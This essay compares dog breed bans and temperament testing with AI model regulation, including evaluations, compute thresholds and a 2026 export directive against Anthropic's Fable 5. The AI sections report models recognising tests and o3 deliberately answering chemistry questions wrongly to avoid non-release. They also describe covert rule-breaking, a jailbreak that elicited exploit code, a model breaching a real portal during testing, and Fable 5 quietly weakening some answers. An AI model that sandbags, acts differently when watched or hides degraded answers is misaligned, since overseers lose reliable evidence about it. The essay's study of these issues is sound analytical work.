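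Lower Saxony tests a dog because of something it is suspected of having done, but Washington State lets a dog with no record take a test to escape a rule about its breed. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 16.08.110* (2019), a city or county may restrict a breed only if it exempts any dog that passes the American Kennel Club's Canine Good Citizen test or a reasonably equivalent one. The exemption must last at least two years and be renewable by retesting, and a dog that fails must get another chance within a reasonable time. When the law took effect in January 2020, some local governments added the exemption to their rules and others scrapped their breed rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Regulation of Dog Breeds*. Omaha, Nebraska, already had a similar exemption.

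The Canine Good Citizen test has ten parts. The dog must let a friendly stranger approach and pet it, walk through a crowd on a loose lead, sit and stay when told, and keep calm around another dog. A dog that growls or snaps at anyone fails. Animal Farm Foundation's *Washington State Still Allows Breed Specific Legislation* objects that this is an obedience test and doesn't measure temperament. The objection is largely right, since nobody in the test corners the dog, reaches for its food or threatens its owner. But an owner who has trained a dog well enough to pass is probably more careful than average, so the test may pick out safer households even if it doesn't show how the dog behaves under threat. The statute does not require anyone to check whether exempted dogs bite less afterwards.

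### Why most flagged dogs are safe

Suppose 20 of a town's 1,000 dogs are dangerous, and a test gives the right answer for 80 per cent of dangerous dogs and 80 per cent of safe ones. It flags 16 of the 20 dangerous dogs and 196 of the 980 safe ones. Only about 7.5 per cent of the 212 flagged dogs are dangerous.

Statisticians call the share of dangerous dogs that the test catches its sensitivity, and the share of safe dogs that it clears its specificity. If *p* is the share of all dogs that are dangerous, then:

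share of flagged dogs that are dangerous = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The result depends heavily on *p*, which is unrelated to the quality of the test. The table keeps the same 80 per cent test and changes only the number of dangerous dogs.

| Dangerous dogs per 1,000 | Dogs flagged | Share of flagged dogs that are dangerous | Share of passed dogs that are dangerous |
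|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 212 | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 320 | 50% | 5.9% |

This favours testing dogs after an incident, as Lower Saxony does. Dangerous dogs are much more common among those that have already bitten, so a bad result is far more informative. But a good result is less reassuring. In the last row, a dog that passes is still about three times as likely to be dangerous as an untested dog in a town where 20 in 1,000 are.

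Allowing a second attempt makes both safe and dangerous dogs more likely to pass. If the two results were unrelated, 96 per cent of safe dogs and 36 per cent of dangerous dogs would pass at least once. Real results are related, because a dog that is nervous of strangers will be nervous both times, so the true figures would lie between these and the figures for a single test.

### How well shelter tests predict biting

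Patronek and Bradley applied the base-rate argument to shelter tests. From surveys and shelter records, they estimated that about 16 per cent of the dogs tested would show problem behaviour in a new home, such as biting, growling or snapping. They knew of no shelter test with established accuracy, so they borrowed figures from tools that predict violent offending in people, with a sensitivity of 92 per cent and a specificity of 36 per cent. At those rates, only 22 per cent of flagged dogs would go on to show problem behaviour. Even if sensitivity and specificity were both 85 per cent, which they called wildly optimistic, the share would be 52 per cent.

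When a test is correct for 52 per cent of the dogs it flags, its flags are more than three times as likely to be correct as those made by tossing a coin. Problem dogs make up about 16 per cent of the whole group, so a shelter that flagged dogs by coin toss would be correct for about 16 per cent of them. The test would still be a terrible basis for killing dogs, because nearly half of those killed would have been fine.

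Patronek and Bradley also cite a field study with better results than their own optimistic case. In it, 330 privately owned dogs, recruited from breeders and behaviour consultants, went through 16 staged situations outdoors, and their owners answered questions about at least a year of life at home afterwards. With a slightly lenient pass mark, sensitivity was 67 per cent and specificity 95 per cent. At a prevalence of 16 per cent, a test that accurate would be correct for about 72 per cent of the dogs it flagged. So their claim that no plausible combination of figures does much better than a coin toss is too strong. But these dogs were pets living with their owners, and the results don't show that the test would work on a frightened stray.

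The follow-up studies of shelter dogs are few and poor. In one, by Patronek and Bradley's calculation from its published table, about 61 per cent of the flagged dogs went on to show the behaviour. In another, the shelter had put down every dog that failed, so nobody could learn how many would have been safe. Of the dogs that passed, 40.9 per cent lunged, growled, snarled, snapped or bit within 13 months. For comparison, 41 per cent of ordinary pets in a survey at veterinary practices had growled or snarled. None of the follow-ups reported an injurious bite, though it isn't clear that all the researchers asked about them.

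Tests for food guarding did particularly badly. Few dogs identified as guarding their food still did so after three months in a home, although many new owners ignored the shelter's advice and picked up the bowl while the dog was eating. Owners returned these dogs less often than the shelter's other dogs, and never for guarding food.

A later review led by Patronek found that no shelter test met accepted scientific standards for routine use, according to AVMA's *Study: Shelter behavior assessments not valid* (2019). The reviewers called for a moratorium on deciding a dog's fate by a test alone. Maddie's Fund (2016), a shelter charity, had already denied that Patronek and Bradley had advised shelters in their earlier paper to stop evaluating dogs. They did want to drop the provocative tests and have shelters instead take a careful history, rule out dogs that have seriously injured someone or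 are too threatening to handle, and watch the rest on walks and in play with people and other dogs. Both had ties to the National Canine Research Council, Patronek as a paid consultant and Bradley as an employee. Their arithmetic is sound, but they chose inputs that favored their conclusion.

Independent researchers are hardly more optimistic. *Comparison of behavioural tendencies between "dangerous dogs" and other domestic dog breeds* (Hammond, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) describes the ability to predict which individual dogs may be aggressive as very limited. Tests for working dogs have a better record. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability and Validity of Behavioural Tests* found several that predicted success in guide or police work, including one of how well puppies retrieved at eight weeks, although others predicted little. Willingness to retrieve is common, and trainers can see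 it every day in much the same form as the job requires, whereas serious bites are rare and whatever provokes them may never have happened in front of an assessor.

### Structured professional judgement

British courts often have to decide whether a particular dog is a danger to the public. *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement*, a 2026 proposal by psychologists and an animal behaviour specialist at the University of Lincoln, points out that the experts who advise them need no registration or training in assessing risk. Each expert can choose how to provoke the dog and how to interpret its reactions. In Lennox's case, for example, the three experts met the dog in different conditions and formed different impressions.

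The Lincoln team wants to borrow structured professional judgement, a method from forensic psychology. Psychologists used to judge whether a prisoner was dangerous largely by intuition. Statistical checklists improved on that, but relied mostly on facts that cannot change, such as past convictions. Under structured professional judgement, the assessor works through a fixed list of evidence-based risk factors (one well-known list for violence has 20), decides how far each applies, and then makes an overall judgement and a plan for reducing the risk.

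For dogs, the team would first define the behaviour to be predicted as biting a human, excluding growling and fights with other dogs. Researchers would then review the evidence, choose a list of factors and write guidance for each. For unmanaged health problems, the proposal's example, an assessor would consider whether the dog was in pain and what side effects its medicine might have, and a vet might be able to remove the cause. Other factors would cover the owner and the home, which a test on neutral ground leaves out. Rehoming staff already use such factors informally, but in one study only four of the 37 they thought important had evidence linking them to human safety.

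No such tool for dogs exists yet. Patronek and Bradley took their figures for how badly a dog test might perform from a review of risk assessment tools for people, which included tools of this kind. Structured judgement does not change the base rate, so most dogs it rated as high risk might still never bite anyone, a weakness the proposal hardly addresses. Its advantage is that it recommends ways to manage the risk. Treating a dog's sore hip or keeping the dog away from visiting toddlers does little harm if the assessor was wrong, whereas putting the dog down cannot be undone.

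### What testers look for in an AI model

Before releasing a model, developers usually test what it can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work. To measure abilities, they might ask it to break into a practice network or solve biology problems whose answers could help someone make a weapon. To measure tendencies, they give it a task, some files and an opportunity to cheat, and record how often it cheats. To test safeguards, people try to trick it into giving help it is supposed to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs similar tests on models from leading developers, sometimes before release. Testers may switch off the filters around a model to find out what it could do if someone got past them.

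Many of these tests are easier to run than any test of a dog. Because copies of a model are identical, a tester can run a thousand at once, and none of them remembers an earlier attempt. Testers can change one word of the instructions and compare the results, which wouldn't work as well with a dog that remembers the first test. They can also simulate a dangerous situation without putting a child or a stray cat at risk.

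When the behaviour is rare, though, testers face the same limit as the breeder whose 60 pups had never bitten seriously. After *n* clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, so ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean trials. Running that many is possible for short questions but very expensive for an agent that works for hours on each task. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble how customers will use the model.

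Tests often don't resemble real use. Testers write tidy tasks, while customers paste in half-finished emails, connect the model to their bank accounts and leave it running overnight. Tests also aren't always as isolated as testers believe. The OpenAI model that got into Australia's Medicare portal did so during an evaluation, so the test caused a real breach when it should at most have simulated one.

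### Models that recognise a test

A dog behaves differently in a strange place, but as far as anyone knows it does not work out that it is probably being tested. Language models can do something close to this. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for human judges and 50 per cent for random guessing.

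In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, examined whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. They gave models chances to act covertly, such as by secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on purpose. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 read that models which did too well on a chemistry test would not be released, and it deliberately got some answers wrong. Over one experimental training run, the share of test transcripts in which the model wrote that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, though nobody had trained it to spot tests.

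The researchers then altered the model's written reasoning, and covert actions became rarer when it mentioned a test and more common when it did not. This is much better evidence than a correlation that mentioning a test affects the model's behaviour. The researchers had also trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception, which cut its covert actions from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also more often mentioned being tested, and they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

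The more often a model recognises a test, the more this distorts the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real cases and never in tests it recognises. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, testers will measure 8 per cent, which is close enough to the real rate to alert them. If it recognises nine-tenths, they will measure 1 per cent and may release it. Counting models' written remarks about being tested probably underestimates how often they recognise tests, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Both papers studied models from 2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since.

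Training on a test can make its results less reliable. A developer who retrains a model until it passes may get a model that behaves well in general, or one that behaves well only in situations similar to the test. Dog owners may also be tempted to train for a test, and classes that prepare dogs for the Canine Good Citizen test are easy to find. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of training and by replaying real conversations, with users' consent, to see how the new model would have answered.

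### How long a pass stays valid

A dog changes slowly, so Washington's two-year minimum for its exemption is reasonable. A model's weights change only when somebody changes them, but they can then change a great deal in an afternoon. The experiments with insecure code showed that a short round of fine-tuning can alter a model's answers to questions on other subjects. A pass therefore applies only to one set of weights in one system. Once a customer fine-tunes the model or connects it to new tools, even a week-old result becomes much weaker evidence. If the weights are published, the developer may not know about the change.

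Monitoring a model after release avoids some of these problems, because the developer sees real use. But false alarms are a problem again, as with the 196 safe dogs. Suppose 100 of a million conversations involve serious misbehaviour, and an automatic monitor correctly classifies 99 per cent of both the bad and the harmless ones. It flags 99 bad conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. A developer can tolerate this if staff read every flagged conversation before acting. A false alarm then means a few minutes of reading and some loss of privacy, while a shelter dog that fails its test by mistake may be put down.

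## Does regulating AI by model class repeat the faults of breed bans?

Testing models one at a time is slow and can miss dangers, so governments also write rules for classes of models. Critics of breed lists object that the lists include harmless dogs. Whether the same criticism applies to an AI rule depends on how the rule defines its class of models and what it requires.

### Five ways to sort models

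| Sorted by | Example | Consequence of being in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | EU AI Act, above 10²⁵ operations | The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| Developer's size | Statutes in California, New York and Illinois | The developer must publish how it manages the worst risks |
| Measured capability | US executive order of 2 June 2026 | The developer may give the government early access |
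| Country of origin | Bans on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products on official devices | Officials may not use them for work |
| Name | US directive of 12 June 2026, ended on 30 June | Foreign nationals may not use the model without US permission |

As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission decides. The developer is in much the same position as the owner of a suspected pit bull in Britain, who has to show that the dog isn't one. But if the developer fails, it has to test and report on its model, while the dog's owner may lose the dog.

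A rule can also combine criteria. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses definitions based on technical inputs, capability and the setting in which people use a model. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that both have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

The June executive order relies on tests. It gave agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), developers can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. By its own terms, the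 order does not authorise a licensing requirement. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", so the system may be less voluntary than its terms imply.

Bans on DeepSeek usually cover only government devices. Australia told its government departments in February 2025 to remove the company's products, and Texas barred them from state devices. Private citizens in both places can still use them.

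### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for risky requests and block them. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

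Three days later, at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the letter required the company to get US permission before letting any foreign national, anywhere, use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By 9.59 that evening, software that called the models got an error message directing its users to Opus 4.8, according to *Grounded* (aicentral).

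The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Officials said a trusted partner had found one that gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

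In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the same material, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5.

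If that is right, the order cut off help that a foreign attacker could easily have got from another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though anyone with the Amazon report can easily repeat the comparison. It also covers only one technique. Anthropic accepts that nobody can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Because only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, officials could reasonably have worried more about the next jailbreak than about this one.

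On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

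The case also affected other companies. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the administration, but said it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default. Lawyers questioned whether export controls can govern access to an AI model. Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time).

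At the time, Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon over a March decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. There is no evidence that the dispute influenced the directive. But when a rule names one company's products, people may suspect a link, and officials who act without published criteria will find it hard to rebut them. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set by statute and based on technical facts.

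### Can officials tell which models belong?

Owners, police and experts often disagree about whether a dog belongs to a banned type. A model's name is much easier to check than a dog's type, but the June directive also required Anthropic to identify foreigners, which it couldn't do. Its customers had a similar problem, so Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for internal tools that called the models under an alias or through another firm's software. A foreign employee might be using Fable 5 through such a tool without knowing it.

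A model's name doesn't guarantee its behaviour, either. At launch, Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. After developers protested, it apologised, promised to tell users whenever it restricted an answer, and kept the name Fable 5 after the change.

Computation looks more objective. For a typical language model, the main round of training takes roughly this many operations:

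*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of pieces of text the model processes in training. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth below the EU's threshold. But developers then train it further to reason and follow instructions. If that later training makes up 20 per cent of all the operations, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

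Whether a rule covers a model can depend on which computation regulators count. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether the total should include computation used to generate artificial training data or to repeat work after a training run fails. American states may answer differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not in another. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting repeated work and abandoned versions, because developers could otherwise hide much of the process.

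Once regulators settle these questions, two people with the same records should get nearly the same total, which makes this method more consistent than breed identification. But the records belong to the developer, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. This is like having owners of suspected XL Bullies measure their own dogs and report the height.

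An owner can measure a dog at home, but Ropes & Gray warn that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will meet the NSA's classified criteria. Secrecy does have one clear advantage, because developers can't train a model to pass a test they have never seen.

A model's origin becomes hard to trace once its developer publishes the weights, as DeepSeek has done. An American firm can download them, fine-tune them and sell the resulting model under a new name. That model has mixed ancestry, like a mongrel, and a ban on a Chinese company's products may or may not cover it.

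### Does the class predict harm?

Copies of a model are identical, so a rule that names one model is more like an order about one dog than a ban on a breed. The June directive was more like a breed ban in sorting users by nationality. Nationality is a very poor guide to who will misuse a model, and the directive did not cover an American who knew the jailbreak.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to what it can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that for several years larger training runs brought fairly predictable gains in capability, so regulators could estimate what a planned run would yield. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes the resulting American policy as motivated by effects but triggered by inputs. Breed laws have the same structure, since legislators who worried about deaths wrote rules about a dog's height and head shape.

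The amount of computation used to train a model has become a less reliable guide to its capability. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks, including programming. Developers had found that extra training in reasoning after the main round improved a model as much as a larger main round would have, using far less computation.

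In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that had spent about $200 million on the main round of training and $2 million on later training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. A bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, and the governor vetoed, covered models costing at least $100 million in computation. On these figures, it would have covered the first model but not the second, though the two perform equally well.

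Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more computation on GPT-5 overall once experiments are included. Epoch AI also expected the trend to reverse with GPT-6. GPT-5 may well have exceeded the EU's threshold, as GPT-4.5 did. The estimate is stronger evidence against using computation to rank leading models than against using a low threshold to catch all of them.

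Other models show the same weakness. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as a model trained with an unusually large amount of computation that did not clearly beat its rivals. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many much larger ones in mathematics and programming. It also improved when it had longer to work on a question. That extra computation happens after training, so a threshold for training computation doesn't count it.

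A fixed threshold also becomes less selective over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of computation for the largest models at about six months. At that rate, the largest training run grows 64-fold in three years, and a threshold that only the leading developers passed at first would soon cover others well behind them. Computation may be growing more slowly among the best models, as Epoch AI found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its computation.

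Testing a model's abilities avoids most of these errors because it measures what regulators are worried about. But skill at finding software flaws helps people fix them as much as it helps people exploit them, so a high score can't show which use will be more common. Similarly, measuring dogs' bite strength would identify the ones that could do the most damage but be little help in predicting which ones will bite.

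Origin may predict some harms better than others. Officials often worry that a Chinese company will store what they type on servers in China. A copy of DeepSeek's weights running on an Australian computer doesn't have to send anything abroad, so the server's location matters more for that concern than the developer's nationality. A hidden trigger, like the one in the insecure code experiments, is a better reason to consider origin. A buyer who can't rule one out by testing might reasonably consider who trained the model, as a puppy buyer considers the breeder.

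### What people use instead

A breed ban prevents few injuries if owners replace the banned dogs with others that bite as often. Anthropic's customers could switch models in minutes, and the error message showed them what to switch to. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the substitutes included a Chinese model that the Commerce Department couldn't shut off.

How much a ban achieves depends on the gap between the listed model and the best unlisted one. Suppose an attacker succeeds 10 per cent of the time with no AI, 20 per cent with the listed model and 18 per cent with the best unlisted one. Even if every attacker obeyed the ban, it would remove only a fifth of the help AI gave them. If the best unlisted model raised the rate only to 11 per cent, the ban would remove nine-tenths.

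That gap tends to close. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* suggests that abilities seen in the leading models are likely to be widely and freely available in less than a year. A restriction on a leading model is therefore better understood as a delay. Unlike a breed ban, it can still give defenders a valuable head start, for example if they use Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good.

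Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a highly capable model with less training computation than the rule covers. A developer can:

- fine-tune a smaller model that already exists;
- reuse parts of existing models;
- expand an existing model;
- let the finished model use much more computation when it answers.

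A breeder who produces XL Bullies just under the minimum height similarly avoids the ban, but his shorter dogs are at least slightly weaker, whereas a model that avoids the threshold in one of these ways may be no weaker.

### What enforcement costs

The XL Bully ban filled police kennels with dogs that officers had to feed while courts decided what to do with them. A computation threshold for AI models costs the authorities much less to enforce, because few companies exceed it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can train a model at the frontier, and that each does so once or twice a year, so a regulator could have a named official for every company.

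The June directive took the government little more than a letter and two and a half weeks of meetings, and most of the burden fell on others. Anthropic says it was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and companies that had built Fable 5 into their software had to find every connection to it and choose a replacement. Greenberg Traurig added that they should check their promises to customers and their data-handling rules before switching. Some of the burden remained after access returned, because the new classifier interrupts more programmers who are doing nothing wrong.

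Law-abiding dog owners bear a similar burden when their dogs must wear muzzles. But the police also pay a lot for each dog they seize, so chief constables have more reason to ask whether a seizure was worthwhile than an official who can switch off a model for everyone by sending one letter.

### Fewer incidents or fewer catastrophes?

Breed laws seem to make little difference to ordinary bites, though they might still prevent some of the worst injuries. Most laws about frontier models explicitly focus on the worst cases. California's vetoed bill covered "critical harms", such as mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million. A law like that could work perfectly without changing the number of people who get bad medical advice from a chatbot, since a model far below every threshold can give it.

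Counting everyday AI incidents is therefore a poor test of such a law, just as counting all dog bites is a poor test of a law aimed at killings. In a commentary on frontier policy, the Institute for Law & AI similarly argues that different AI risks call for different criteria for deciding whom a rule covers. A rule on discrimination in hiring should cover small, simple programs that sort job applications, but a rule on biological weapons can ignore them.

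The drawback is that nobody may ever know whether a law meant to prevent AI catastrophes works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year and a law halves it. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe is about 82 per cent without the law and 90 per cent with it, so 20 such years would be almost no evidence either way. Researchers evaluating a breed ban can at least count hospital admissions. For frontier AI laws, they would have to study near misses, such as break-ins by AI agents during testing, and check whether developers covered by the law caught them sooner.

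### The case for a coarse rule

Most of the laws in the table impose duties, and more false alarms are acceptable when the consequences are this mild. If a threshold wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer pays for tests and paperwork, and customers keep using the model. If a breed law wrongly covers a harmless dog, the owner has to muzzle it for life and may have to persuade a court to let it live.

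Some invented figures show how regulating a whole class of models might be worthwhile. Suppose a threshold covers 20 models a year and compliance costs £5 million for each, or £100 million in total. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing £1 trillion, the expected loss is £1 billion a year. The law breaks even if it reduces that chance by a tenth, even if 19 of the 20 models could never have caused a disaster. If the chance is one in 100,000, the same law costs far more than it saves. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, so this argument supports cheap duties much better than expensive ones.

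Regulators can also apply a computation threshold before a dangerous model exists. The US order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required cloud companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster takes about 12 days at full speed, or about five weeks at a third of full speed, to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which developers themselves had to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the order showed such reporting to be practical, although nobody tested how accurate it would be if a company tried to cheat. A regulator who hears about a run when it begins has some time to prepare. Ability tests can't give that warning because there is nothing to test until training is well under way.

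*Beyond Training* accepts computation thresholds as a first screen for models that may be highly capable, but denies that they can govern what happens after training. Such a screen can work even if computation doesn't closely match danger, as long as the threshold is low enough to catch nearly every dangerous model and a second step clears the harmless ones with little trouble.

This defence is weakest at its second step, because the duties may achieve little. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no current American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that the three leading developers have each gone back on or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. ARI campaigns for stricter law, but its complaint points to a real trade-off. Lighter duties make a crude threshold easier to excuse, but they are also less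 likely to prevent catastrophes.

The defence also doesn't cover the June directive, which imposed a ban, or the blocked releases that ARI describes. Those decisions need evidence about the particular model, just as a court would want evidence about a particular dog before ordering its destruction.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI by company instead of by model. Their law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. Dean Ball co-wrote the proposal before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

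They compare how American law regulates medicines and financial companies. It mostly regulates medicines one by one, because a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier when its maker changes something. It regulates many financial firms as whole companies, because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product dangerous. They think AI is more like banking, since a developer keeps changing its models and the systems around them.

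Some of the dangers of AI development don't come from any one model. A rival state might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety tests. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, each below the regulatory threshold, and get a system as capable as one large model. Regulating the whole company deals with these cases more easily. It also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model, because the company could report any major change in what its systems can do.

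Epoch AI's figures give the proposal some support. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. A $1 billion trigger would have covered the company in both years, however it built its next model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to using dangerous abilities to trigger regulation, since developers would then have a reason not to look for them. The known-tendency rule for dogs has the same flaw. A trigger based on spending avoids this problem because the company has the same duties whatever its tests find.

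One objection is that a developer could split itself into several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts can already treat connected companies as one, for example through the tests of common control in banking law, and that the split would be obvious in an industry with so few large firms. This seems convincing for a company like OpenAI, but may be less so for a foreign group whose accounts American officials can't inspect.

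The draft wording has its own problem. It covers research meant to produce models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company that wanted to avoid the law could argue about that phrase for years, whereas a count of operations at least gives a number. Spending is also an imperfect proxy for danger. A firm may spend $1 billion on mediocre models, and a smaller one may build a dangerous model cheaply, especially if it starts from weights published by someone else.

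Ball and Ramakrishnan take seriously the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread widely, in which case a law covering only the largest developers would miss many of the people who could do harm. They expect that such a law would still be necessary, because the newest dangers would probably appear first at the largest firms, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They think strict rules on who may possess powerful models might then be justified, but these would seriously restrict personal liberty and might not work unless other countries joined in. They have more confidence in protecting hospitals, power grids and other essential services against attack, partly with the help of the most advanced models.

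They also consider a mixed version, in which training one model above a threshold brings the whole company under the law. California's law is close to this but adds a revenue condition. The nearest equivalent in dog law is England's licensing of breeders, which applies to every breed. An inspector can look at everything a large breeder does, including with breeds that no legislator has thought to list. Licensing doesn't cover someone who breeds two litters of aggressive dogs a year and sells them privately, just as a law for large AI developers wouldn't cover someone who downloads a model and retrains it at home.
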